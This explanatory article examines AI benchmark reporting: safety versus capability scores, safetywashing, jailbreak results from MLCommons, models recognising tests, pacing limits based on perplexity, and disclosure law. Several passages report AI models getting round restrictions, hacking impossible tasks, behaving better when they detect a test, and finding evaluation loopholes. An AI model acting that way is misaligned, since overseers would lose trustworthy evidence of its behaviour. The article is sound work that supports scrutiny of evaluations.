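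Small samples also make a perfect safety result less reassuring than it looks. If a model commits no violations in 500 runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent, or 6,000 violations in a million tasks. On OpenAI's internal test of whether a model tries to get round restrictions, Sol did so in 0.29 percent of cases and Astra in 0.00 percent. OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't work out how much lower Astra's true rate must be.

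Testers can find rare failures much faster by creating situations that provoke them. At Sol's rate of 48.2 percent on the impossible hacking tasks, ten runs would almost certainly reveal the problem. But this rate can't show how often a model will misbehave for ordinary customers, who may rarely give it an impossible task. Monitoring real use is a better way to measure that, although it finds harm only after it has happened.

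The arithmetic is the same for safety and capability benchmarks, so it can't explain why developers publish more of one than the other. But it does mean that a high average on ordinary tasks is very weak evidence that a model won't occasionally do something terrible.

### Best efforts at harmless tasks

Every task in SWE-bench asks for something useful, and a human programmer has already solved it. The model never has to refuse, and it never earns credit for replying that a task is impossible, even on faulty tasks where that reply would be close to the truth. Safety researchers want to know what a model does when someone asks for help with a crime, or when it can't succeed by honest means, but SWE-bench isn't designed to test either.

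On a capability benchmark, refusing counts as failing. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refuse most of the questions. The launch table shows a dash for these results, and only a footnote explains that refusals are the reason. The refusals could reflect good safeguards or excessive caution, but a reader can't tell which from the table.

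Developers often remove safeguards to measure ability, as xAI did for WMDP. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and the figures it gives for the Fable models on ExploitGym come from Mythos. Removing safeguards is the right way to find out what a model could do for an attacker, but it does not show how often the released system would help one.

A better score doesn't reliably mean better behaviour. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5.5 as an improvement on Opus 5 in coding and other work. In tests of agents without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A greater general willingness to help could explain both results. GPT-6 Astra became both more capable and better at staying within its permissions,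 so ability and safe behaviour can improve together.

OpenAI's results on computer use show how different two models with similar ability can be. The benchmark OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model operates a desktop computer. OpenAI's internal safety test uses computer tasks that it selected to provoke bad behaviour:

| Model | OSWorld 2.0 score (higher is better) | Internal safety test (lower is better) |
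|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 22.0% |

Astra and Opus 5 are 2.4 points apart in ability, but Opus 5's failure rate on the safety test is almost five times Astra's. OpenAI designed the safety test and trained two of these models, so an outside replication would be valuable. However, OpenAI used the same general-purpose scaffold for both companies' models and left out the extra protections in its own products.

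The last column requires different tasks, so changing SWE-bench's scoring could not produce it. Even with different tasks, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

### Questions without one right answer

Exams and bug fixes suit automatic grading because people mostly agree on what counts as correct. They agree much less about fairness.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans for 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 people would repay the loan, and in group B, 40 would. One model predicts perfectly and approves only those 100 people. Another approves 50 from each group, so it refuses ten people in group A who would repay and lends to ten in group B who would not.

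| | Perfect predictor | Equal approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 100% | 90% |
| Difference in approval rates | 20 points | 0 points |

A benchmark that scores correct decisions ranks the perfect predictor first, but the other model comes first if the benchmark scores equal treatment of groups. Someone might reasonably prefer either model, depending, for example, on whether past discrimination caused the difference in repayment. Whoever writes the benchmark has to choose a measure before scoring any answers, and a company that disagrees with that choice has a principled reason not to report the result.

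BBQ's unanswerable questions avoid this difficulty, since hardly anyone would dispute that the right response is to say the text doesn't give the answer. But they cover only a small part of fairness, and don't test whether a model writes warmer job references for men or treats one side of a political argument more favorably. Anthropic tests political even-handedness separately and reports that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Any such score depends on what the test's designers consider a balanced answer.

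Tests can still measure qualities that have no correct answer. Artificial Analysis's AA-PersonalityBench rates models on 30 traits of personality and communication. A higher rating isn't necessarily better, so such results don't fit easily into a table that ranks the highest score first.

Disagreement about the right answer probably explains much of the variety in developers' bias tests. But it can't explain why so few developers report BBQ scores, since BBQ has an answer key. It also doesn't apply to hallucinations or stolen passwords, which almost everyone agrees are bad.

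### Would developers publish a good test if they had one?

It would be unreasonable to expect MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, to detect sabotage. A sceptic could accept these limitations and still say that they don't explain the gap. On this view, developers could publish safety benchmarks next to MMLU and SWE-bench, but they don't because high capability scores win customers.

Hallucination is a good case for checking this because it avoids most of the technical difficulties. AA-Omniscience produces one number per model and needs no human graders. One run is enough because repeated runs give nearly the same score. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions, net scores differed by 0.2 points on average, so leaked answers don't seem to be a problem. Artificial Analysis publishes the results, so developers don't have to run the test themselves.

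OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has a row for hallucination, but it uses an internal benchmark. Astra scores 4.2 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 12.2 percent, and the cells for other companies' models are empty. The table also includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which takes AA-Omniscience into account, but the table omits the 51 percent hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis measured for Astra.

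Readers have no good way to interpret the 4.2 percent figure. Forlini found that OpenAI's announcement first gave 4.2 percent, then 2 percent when the page reappeared later the same day, then 4.2 percent again. Sol's figure went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that its corrections were meant to give the best estimate. That is credible, but 2 points is about half of a 4.2 percent score. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

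Anthropic was more willing to publish bad news, including the slight increase in hallucinations with Opus 5. Someone who had read only Anthropic's account might still be surprised by the 14-point rise that Artificial Analysis found, though the two companies' tests may differ.

Developers have reasonable grounds for leaving AA-Omniscience out of a launch table. It tests models without web search, which many customers use. Its "hallucination rate" is also easy to misread. A buyer who saw 57 percent next to Fable 5.2 might conclude that most of its answers are false, when it gave wrong answers to only about 12 percent of these very difficult questions. But a developer could avoid this confusion by publishing the 12 percent figure or the net score.

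The sceptic is largely right about hallucination. A cheap, comparable test exists, but OpenAI chose to publish results from a private one on which its new model looks much better. It was able to test competitors' models when it wanted to, as it did for computer-use safety, where Astra came first. Incentives less fully explain why behaviour under pressure and permission violations are left out, because neither has an equally simple test that every company could report.

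If developers compete on accuracy, the design of these tests also gives them more reason not to publish hallucination rates, because a model that guesses more can move up the ranking while its hallucination rate gets worse. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Kalai and colleagues doubt that additional hallucination tests will change much while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks score wrong answers.

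The Artificial Analysis index already does this to a small extent. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis gave a weight of 8 percent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 4 percent to avoiding hallucinations. At that weight, the fall in hallucination rate from Sol's 92 percent to Astra's 51 percent adds 0.04 × 41 = 1.6 points to Astra's score. Astra leads Sol by only 0.3 points in OpenAI's table, which uses version 4.1.1. If the weights were the same in both versions, Astra would have ranked below its predecessor without the improvement in hallucination.

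## Would shared safety benchmarks close the gap?

Shared safety benchmarks would close part of the gap, mainly for refusing plainly harmful requests. Suitable tests already exist, and if every developer reported the same ones, as most once did with MMLU and SWE-bench, buyers could compare two models' resistance to misuse as easily as their coding scores. Other aspects of safety are harder to compare, because many safety benchmarks largely measure general ability and the rest often disagree with each other.

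### AILuminate and HELM Safety

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that checks whether a chatbot resists requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, suicide, defamation and privacy. MLCommons, a non-profit industry body, runs the benchmark. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in the working group behind it, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

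The tester sends the chatbot one written prompt at a time. Several language models, trained for the purpose, judge whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of the judgements. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades are relative to a reference system, so "Good" means only that the chatbot is about as safe as that system. The judging models also make mistakes, mostly by calling safe replies unsafe, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade.

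HELM Safety, from Stanford, averages five public tests. BBQ measures social bias, and the other four cover requests related to self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the 37 models from 2024 and 2025 that Stanford HAI charts, 25 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Among the 2025 models, Grok 4 scored lowest at 0.84, while GPT-5, o3 and Kimi K2 shared the top score of 0.98. Stanford HAI suspects that these tests can no longer detect meaningful differences between the leading models.

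The average can also hide a serious weakness. A model with perfect scores on four tests and 0.65 on the fifth would average 0.93, the same as a model that scored 0.93 on all five.

### What happens under attack

The standard AILuminate prompts don't come from expert attackers, but MLCommons has also tested 39 systems with jailbreaks. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 received a lower grade under attack. Of these, 29 fell by one grade and six by two, including five that went from Good to Poor. No system did better than Good. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the average safety score fell by 19.8 percentage points, and by 25.3 points for five systems that also accept images.

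A good ordinary grade is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist someone determined to misuse it. Even the attack results may be too optimistic, because a real attacker can adapt to one particular model. In a preliminary experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used software to refine its prompts automatically, which raised their effectiveness from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds.

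MLCommons removed the systems' names from the attack results, so buyers can't use them to choose between products. Named results would be valuable because the differences between developers can be very large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each model's safeguards reliably. The estimates differed by more than a factor of one hundred. Readers couldn't have worked this out from the models' system cards, because each developer used a different in-house test.

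### Safetywashing

The main objection to shared safety benchmarks is that a higher score may only show that a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, contributed the idea for the paper.

Their method has three steps, which an invented example with three models can illustrate:

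| Model | Knowledge exam | Maths test | General ability score | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | −1.73 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 1.73 | 52 |

1. Put the capability scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. In both capability columns, A becomes −1.22, B becomes 0 and C becomes 1.22.
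2. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that spreads the models out as much as possible when you add up their weighted scores. (The squares of the weights must sum to 1.) Each model's general ability score is its entry in *B* · PC₁. Here both weights are 0.71, so C scores 0.71 × 1.22 + 0.71 × 1.22 = 1.73.
3. Compare the models' order on general ability with their order on the safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here the safety test swaps B and C, and the correlation is 0.5.

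Ren and colleagues applied this to 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU. The first component captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the capability scores, so a single number describes these models' general ability fairly well. They then calculated the correlation for each safety benchmark, after arranging every score so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
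|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising common moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answerable questions | Reading the answer from the text | 0.77 |
| BBQ, unanswerable questions | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
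| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The paper reports an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks. Comparing the top rows with that figure makes them look more extreme than they are, because the table correlates each test with a combined score, not with another single test. A fairer comparison is a typical capability benchmark's correlation with the combined score, which is about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708). ETHICS and TruthfulQA are just below that, so on these models they behaved almost exactly like ordinary capability benchmarks.

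These scores also rise with scale. Among models whose training compute is known or estimated, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with that compute. A developer could therefore report a better "truthfulness" score by training a larger model in the same way as the last one, without doing any work on honesty.

In the two BBQ rows, how well more capable models do depends on whether the text gives the answer. When it does, the question tests reading, and these models do better. They did slightly worse on questions the text doesn't answer. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind has reported results on the answerable questions as a safety metric.

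The choice of formula can matter just as much. Suppose one model gets 90 percent of its answers right and always states 90 percent confidence, while another gets 60 percent right and always states 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a penalty for inaccuracy to the penalty for miscalibration. For a model that is right with probability *p*, the penalty for inaccuracy is *p*(1 − *p*), so the first model gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24, where lower is better. On MMLU, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A shared benchmark for honesty about uncertainty would have to use something like calibration error alone.

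### Does a high correlation matter?

The value of a safety score depends on who is reading it. A hospital that wants a model to make fewer false statements benefits whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues accept that a property can matter for safety and still improve with ability. They argue that such a property will probably improve on its own as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. They also object to companies taking credit for safety work they didn't do. Neither argument justifies withholding the score from customers.

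A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as the paper acknowledges. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero. A negative correlation can also mislead, since a weak model may look safe only because it doesn't understand what the user wants. In a pilot study of questions about images, Ghosh and colleagues found some openly available systems that were "safe by accident" in this way.

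The paper reports a correlation of 0.33 for a test of discrimination in decisions, but with only 26 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The real uncertainty is larger still, because eight of the 26 are versions of the same model, Qwen-1.5. The high correlations are more certain, but they come from models that ranged from tiny to very large. Today's leading models are much closer in ability, so ability may explain less of the difference between them, as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on computer tasks.

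Later work supports the paper's finding that what models tend to do is often separate from what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how agents behave when given tools with dangerous uses. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This result compares only one measure of ability with one of safety, but it suggests that a benchmark of behaviour would give readers information that a capability table doesn't.

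### Safety benchmarks often disagree

If every developer reported the same safety benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks could decide which model looks safest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks ranked models in a similar order when they were supposed to measure the same thing, but safety benchmarks often didn't.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found a similar lack of agreement, with a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. It also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Two of the benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm, seemed to rank a small group of models in opposite orders, but the pattern disappeared on 18 models.

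Disagreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad, since refusing to help a criminal and refusing to flatter a user are different virtues. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measured three separate abilities. A single ability explained 47 percent of the variation, and three explained 77 percent. One of the three was largely a readiness to refuse, and models with more of it tended to do worse on a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless requests.

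This objection applies more strongly to a single safety score than to shared benchmarks in general. A standard table could have separate rows for misuse, honesty, bias and agents' behaviour, with the exact test and version fixed in advance. It would also need a row for wrongly refused requests, because otherwise a developer could improve its safety results by making the model less useful.

### When models recognise the test

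A model can behave better on a safety benchmark because it notices that it is being tested. Coding benchmarks mostly avoid this problem, since a model can't fix a bug just by noticing the test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. In comparisons of one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for people. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026), warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use "and to find loopholes in evaluations".

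A model's good result on a safety test can partly reflect its awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic found some evidence of this in 2025, when it suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests. The model then misbehaved moderately more often in some of the tests.

A standard benchmark is probably more exposed to this than a private one, because its questions keep the same style for years and people discuss them online. Monitoring real use avoids the problem, but each company's users ask for different things, so the results are hard to compare.

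### When safety tests become training targets

Developers can train on safety tests just as they can on coding tests, and some of this training is desirable. If training on a thousand harmful requests teaches a model to refuse such requests in general, the higher score is deserved. The score is misleading if the model has learned only the wording or topics of the test.

AILuminate has two defences against this. First, MLCommons publishes some practice prompts and keeps others hidden, so a developer can't train on the exact questions that decide the grade. Second, a developer may not study the hazard topics and tune a model to refuse questions about them selectively, and a product advertised with a grade must have the same safeguards as the system MLCommons tested. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban. However, the rules depend partly on developers' own declarations, and a ban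 matters only if customers expect to see a grade.

HELM Safety's five tests are public, which makes high scores harder to interpret. Models may have become safer, developers may have trained for these particular tests, or both. Ren and colleagues doubt that informal norms against gaming a benchmark will hold once it becomes popular. They point out that researchers gradually replaced earlier safety metrics with ones that were easier to improve by making models more capable in general.

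### Standardising the report instead of the test

A more modest proposal lets developers keep their own tests but asks them to describe the tests properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out such a standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Among other things, a developer should give:

- the danger the test relates to, with a sample question and answer
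- the number of questions, the scoring method and how graders were checked
- the exact model version, and which safeguards were on
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result
- the score of a human comparison group, and who was in it
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion

A developer can leave out details that might help an attacker, as long as an independent body sees them and confirms this in the report. STREAM grades only how well a company describes a test, so a poor test with a thorough description could score well.

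Developers already meet some of the requirements on this list. OpenAI meets some for its version of the biology test ProtocolQA, though it may simply be following ordinary good practice rather than adopting the standard. McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly simple to extend to other fields. An extended checklist would expose omissions like the unstated number of items in GPT-6 Astra's hallucination test.

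EvalCards, the format that Dhar and colleagues propose, is shorter and covers the whole model. It lists the languages and kinds of input tested, then gives the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score for each capability and safety property. It also has a place for outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues filled in three cards from public documents, and the safety sections were nearly empty. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found one average over six safety datasets, so a reader couldn't separate bias from toxicity. For a small Qwen3 model they found no safety results. Google's announcement of Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned an internal safety review but none of its findings. Three models are too few to describe the industry, but these cards show that outsiders can't complete the safety section when a developer hasn't published the results.

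*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a software system that gathers published results automatically, so developers don't have to compile them, and flags what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing, usually the temperature or the maximum length of the answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 percent of these settings on average and the developers' entries contained none.

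The figure of exactly zero may partly be due to the system missing settings reported in footnotes. Omitting the temperature is also a minor fault on a multiple-choice exam. A more serious problem is that different organisations' scores for the same model on the same metric differed by more than the system's 5 percent threshold in 94 of the 181 cases it compared.

Closing the gap would take both shared benchmarks and better reporting. Two different in-house tests would not be comparable however well they were reported, and two companies can run the same test with different safeguards, instructions or graders, as the two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. It would be easy to combine the two approaches for MASK, the honesty test that both xAI and Anthropic report, because the companies would only have to publish the settings on STREAM's list.

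## Are capability scores used in safety decisions and law?

Yes, capability scores are used in both, though developers rely on them more than the law does. Developers use them to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and the EU's AI Act treats benchmarks as one way to identify the models that need the strictest rules. But the EU, California, New York and Illinois do not tell developers which benchmarks to run, or require them to report safety results in a form that readers can compare.

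### Scores in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The developer describes a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm, tests new models for signs of it, and promises extra safeguards if a model reaches that level. A high score on these tests is therefore a sign of possible danger, whereas launch tables present high scores as strengths.

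OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked "model autonomy", which OpenAI tested partly with SWE-bench Verified. In 2025 OpenAI replaced autonomy with a narrower category, AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. No benchmark measures that directly, so OpenAI infers it from related skills. The GPT-5 system card still listed SWE-bench Verified among the tests. When OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026, it described tracking and forecasting these coding skills as an important part of the framework.

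Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 used the same benchmark with an explicit threshold. To pass, the model had to solve more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour. Passing would have been an early sign that the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but Opus 4 fell short.

By 2026 the best Claude models were solving over 90 percent of the full benchmark, so a threshold of that kind could no longer tell Anthropic much. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a score that combines many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that it puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. The underlying formula is

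expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, a model one unit above it 73 percent, and a model three units above it 95 percent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. Not every model has to take every test, so testers can retire a saturated benchmark and add a harder one without starting the series again.

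A much faster rise in the index could mean that AI was speeding up AI research, but the index couldn't show the cause. Outsiders also can't reproduce Anthropic's figures. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's public index, and its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. For AI research, it reported testing Gemini 2.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR.

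All three companies base safety decisions partly on capability tests, but each chooses its own tests and levels, so the same model could need extra safeguards at one company and not at another.

### What happens when the test is wrong

In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can give a false picture of capabilities, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous depends on the test used to measure the model's capabilities.

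Suppose a company will add safeguards to any model that can solve half the tasks on a coding test. One model really can solve 55 percent of such tasks, but 16.4 percent of the test is broken in a way that makes correct answers fail. (That is the share OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.) The model scores

0.55 × 0.836 = 46 percent,

and the company releases it without the safeguards. A second model can really solve only 46 percent, but the tests are too easy and also pass a tenth of its wrong answers. It scores

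0.46 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 51.4 percent,

and gets safeguards it didn't need. The second mistake costs money and annoys customers. The first could put a dangerous model on the market, so tests that are too strict are the worse fault in a safety framework, even though they look like the cautious choice in a launch table. Contamination usually pushes scores up instead.

Broken tasks can also hide how fast models are improving. Two models that solve 80 and 95 percent of the sound tasks are 1.56 units apart on the scale above, with *a* equal to 1. If both fail every broken task, their scores drop to 67 and 79 percent, and the apparent distance shrinks to 0.65 units. One bad benchmark has little effect on an index of hundreds, but it matters a lot to a company that watches only a handful.

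Even a sound test will understate the danger if the tester doesn't draw out the model's best performance. An attacker can build a good scaffold and keep trying, so the score that matters for safety is the highest one anyone could reasonably get. By that standard, the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 is more informative.

Developers don't base safety decisions on one score alone. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Relying on more than one score offers some protection against a single bad test, but less if several tests have the same fault, as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro did.

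### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about which metric should trigger an industry slowdown. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter each time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

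Developers measure the loss at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's figures and argued that companies should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

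Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't.

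Perplexity avoids some of the problems with MMLU and SWE-bench. It needs no answer key or hidden tests, and a developer can always measure it on new text. Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But perplexity still measures capability. A very low perplexity doesn't show whether a model is honest, which is why OpenAI's proposal needs a separate judgement about whether people can monitor the model.

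### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

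| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The pattern is the same on a smaller scale for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 in capability.

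Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily evade the limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he argues that a change in training methods could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Under a limit, a developer gains from a score that understates its model's ability, whereas in a launch table it gains from one that overstates it.

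Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could cheat. It could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and a single such failure makes perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but Larsen et al. expect that subtler ones exist. Sometimes it wouldn't be clear whether a company was cheating, for example if it changed how its models split words into tokens.

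The third drawback is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways their makers didn't intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the automatically graded tasks on which its models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The same kind of grading fault that makes a benchmark score misleading can teach a model to misbehave when it occurs in training.

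Kaplan would also track a capability score taken after all training is finished, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How much of the proposal survives?

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself named the neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies as challenges, so the two sides are closer than headlines about the dispute suggest.

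A limit on pretraining would probably slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result transfers neatly, particularly if companies had no other way to improve their models.

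OpenAI's history suggests that the effect of a limit could vary a lot over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the company's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the gains in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit would have done very little. Pretraining has been improving quickly since GPT-5.3, and a limit now would have a much larger effect.

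Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and that a company breaking the agreement could use them all at once to catch up. They still think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party ran it, because companies could add further limits later.

Anthropic's preferred capability score also has a weakness, because a company could lower it by leaving out tests on which its model did well or by not trying hard to get good results. The score consists of benchmark results, mostly from tests that only Anthropic can see. But it covers the whole of training, and faking hundreds of results would be harder than changing one number. Someone outside the companies would have to check whichever measure they chose.

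### What the law asks developers to publish

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that gives benchmarks a formal role. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators may assess with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such capabilities. The European Commission can also give a model below that threshold the same classification, and one criterion is its performance on benchmarks and evaluations, including evaluations of its autonomy.

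A developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in the group even though it is above the threshold. Poor benchmark results would be natural evidence for this, so here too a developer might prefer a low score.

Developers of models in the group must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't specify which protocols or tools. Developers must also document the results for the regulator, but they don't have to publish them.

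The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how a company can meet these duties. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a "model report" before releasing a model. The report describes each relevant evaluation, how the developer scored it and how it got the model to perform at its best, and includes at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It also compares scores with human results where possible and across versions of the model, but not with other companies' models. The code tells signatories to consider a long list of dangerous capabilities and propensities, many of which familiar benchmarks barely measure. The developer publishes at most a summary of the report, and only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

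California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure. Large developers, defined as those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must publish their safety frameworks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but they choose which tests to run. Catastrophic risk means something like an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a developer can comply without publishing anything about bias, privacy or ordinary hallucinations.

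New York's RAISE Act is largely modelled on California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so.

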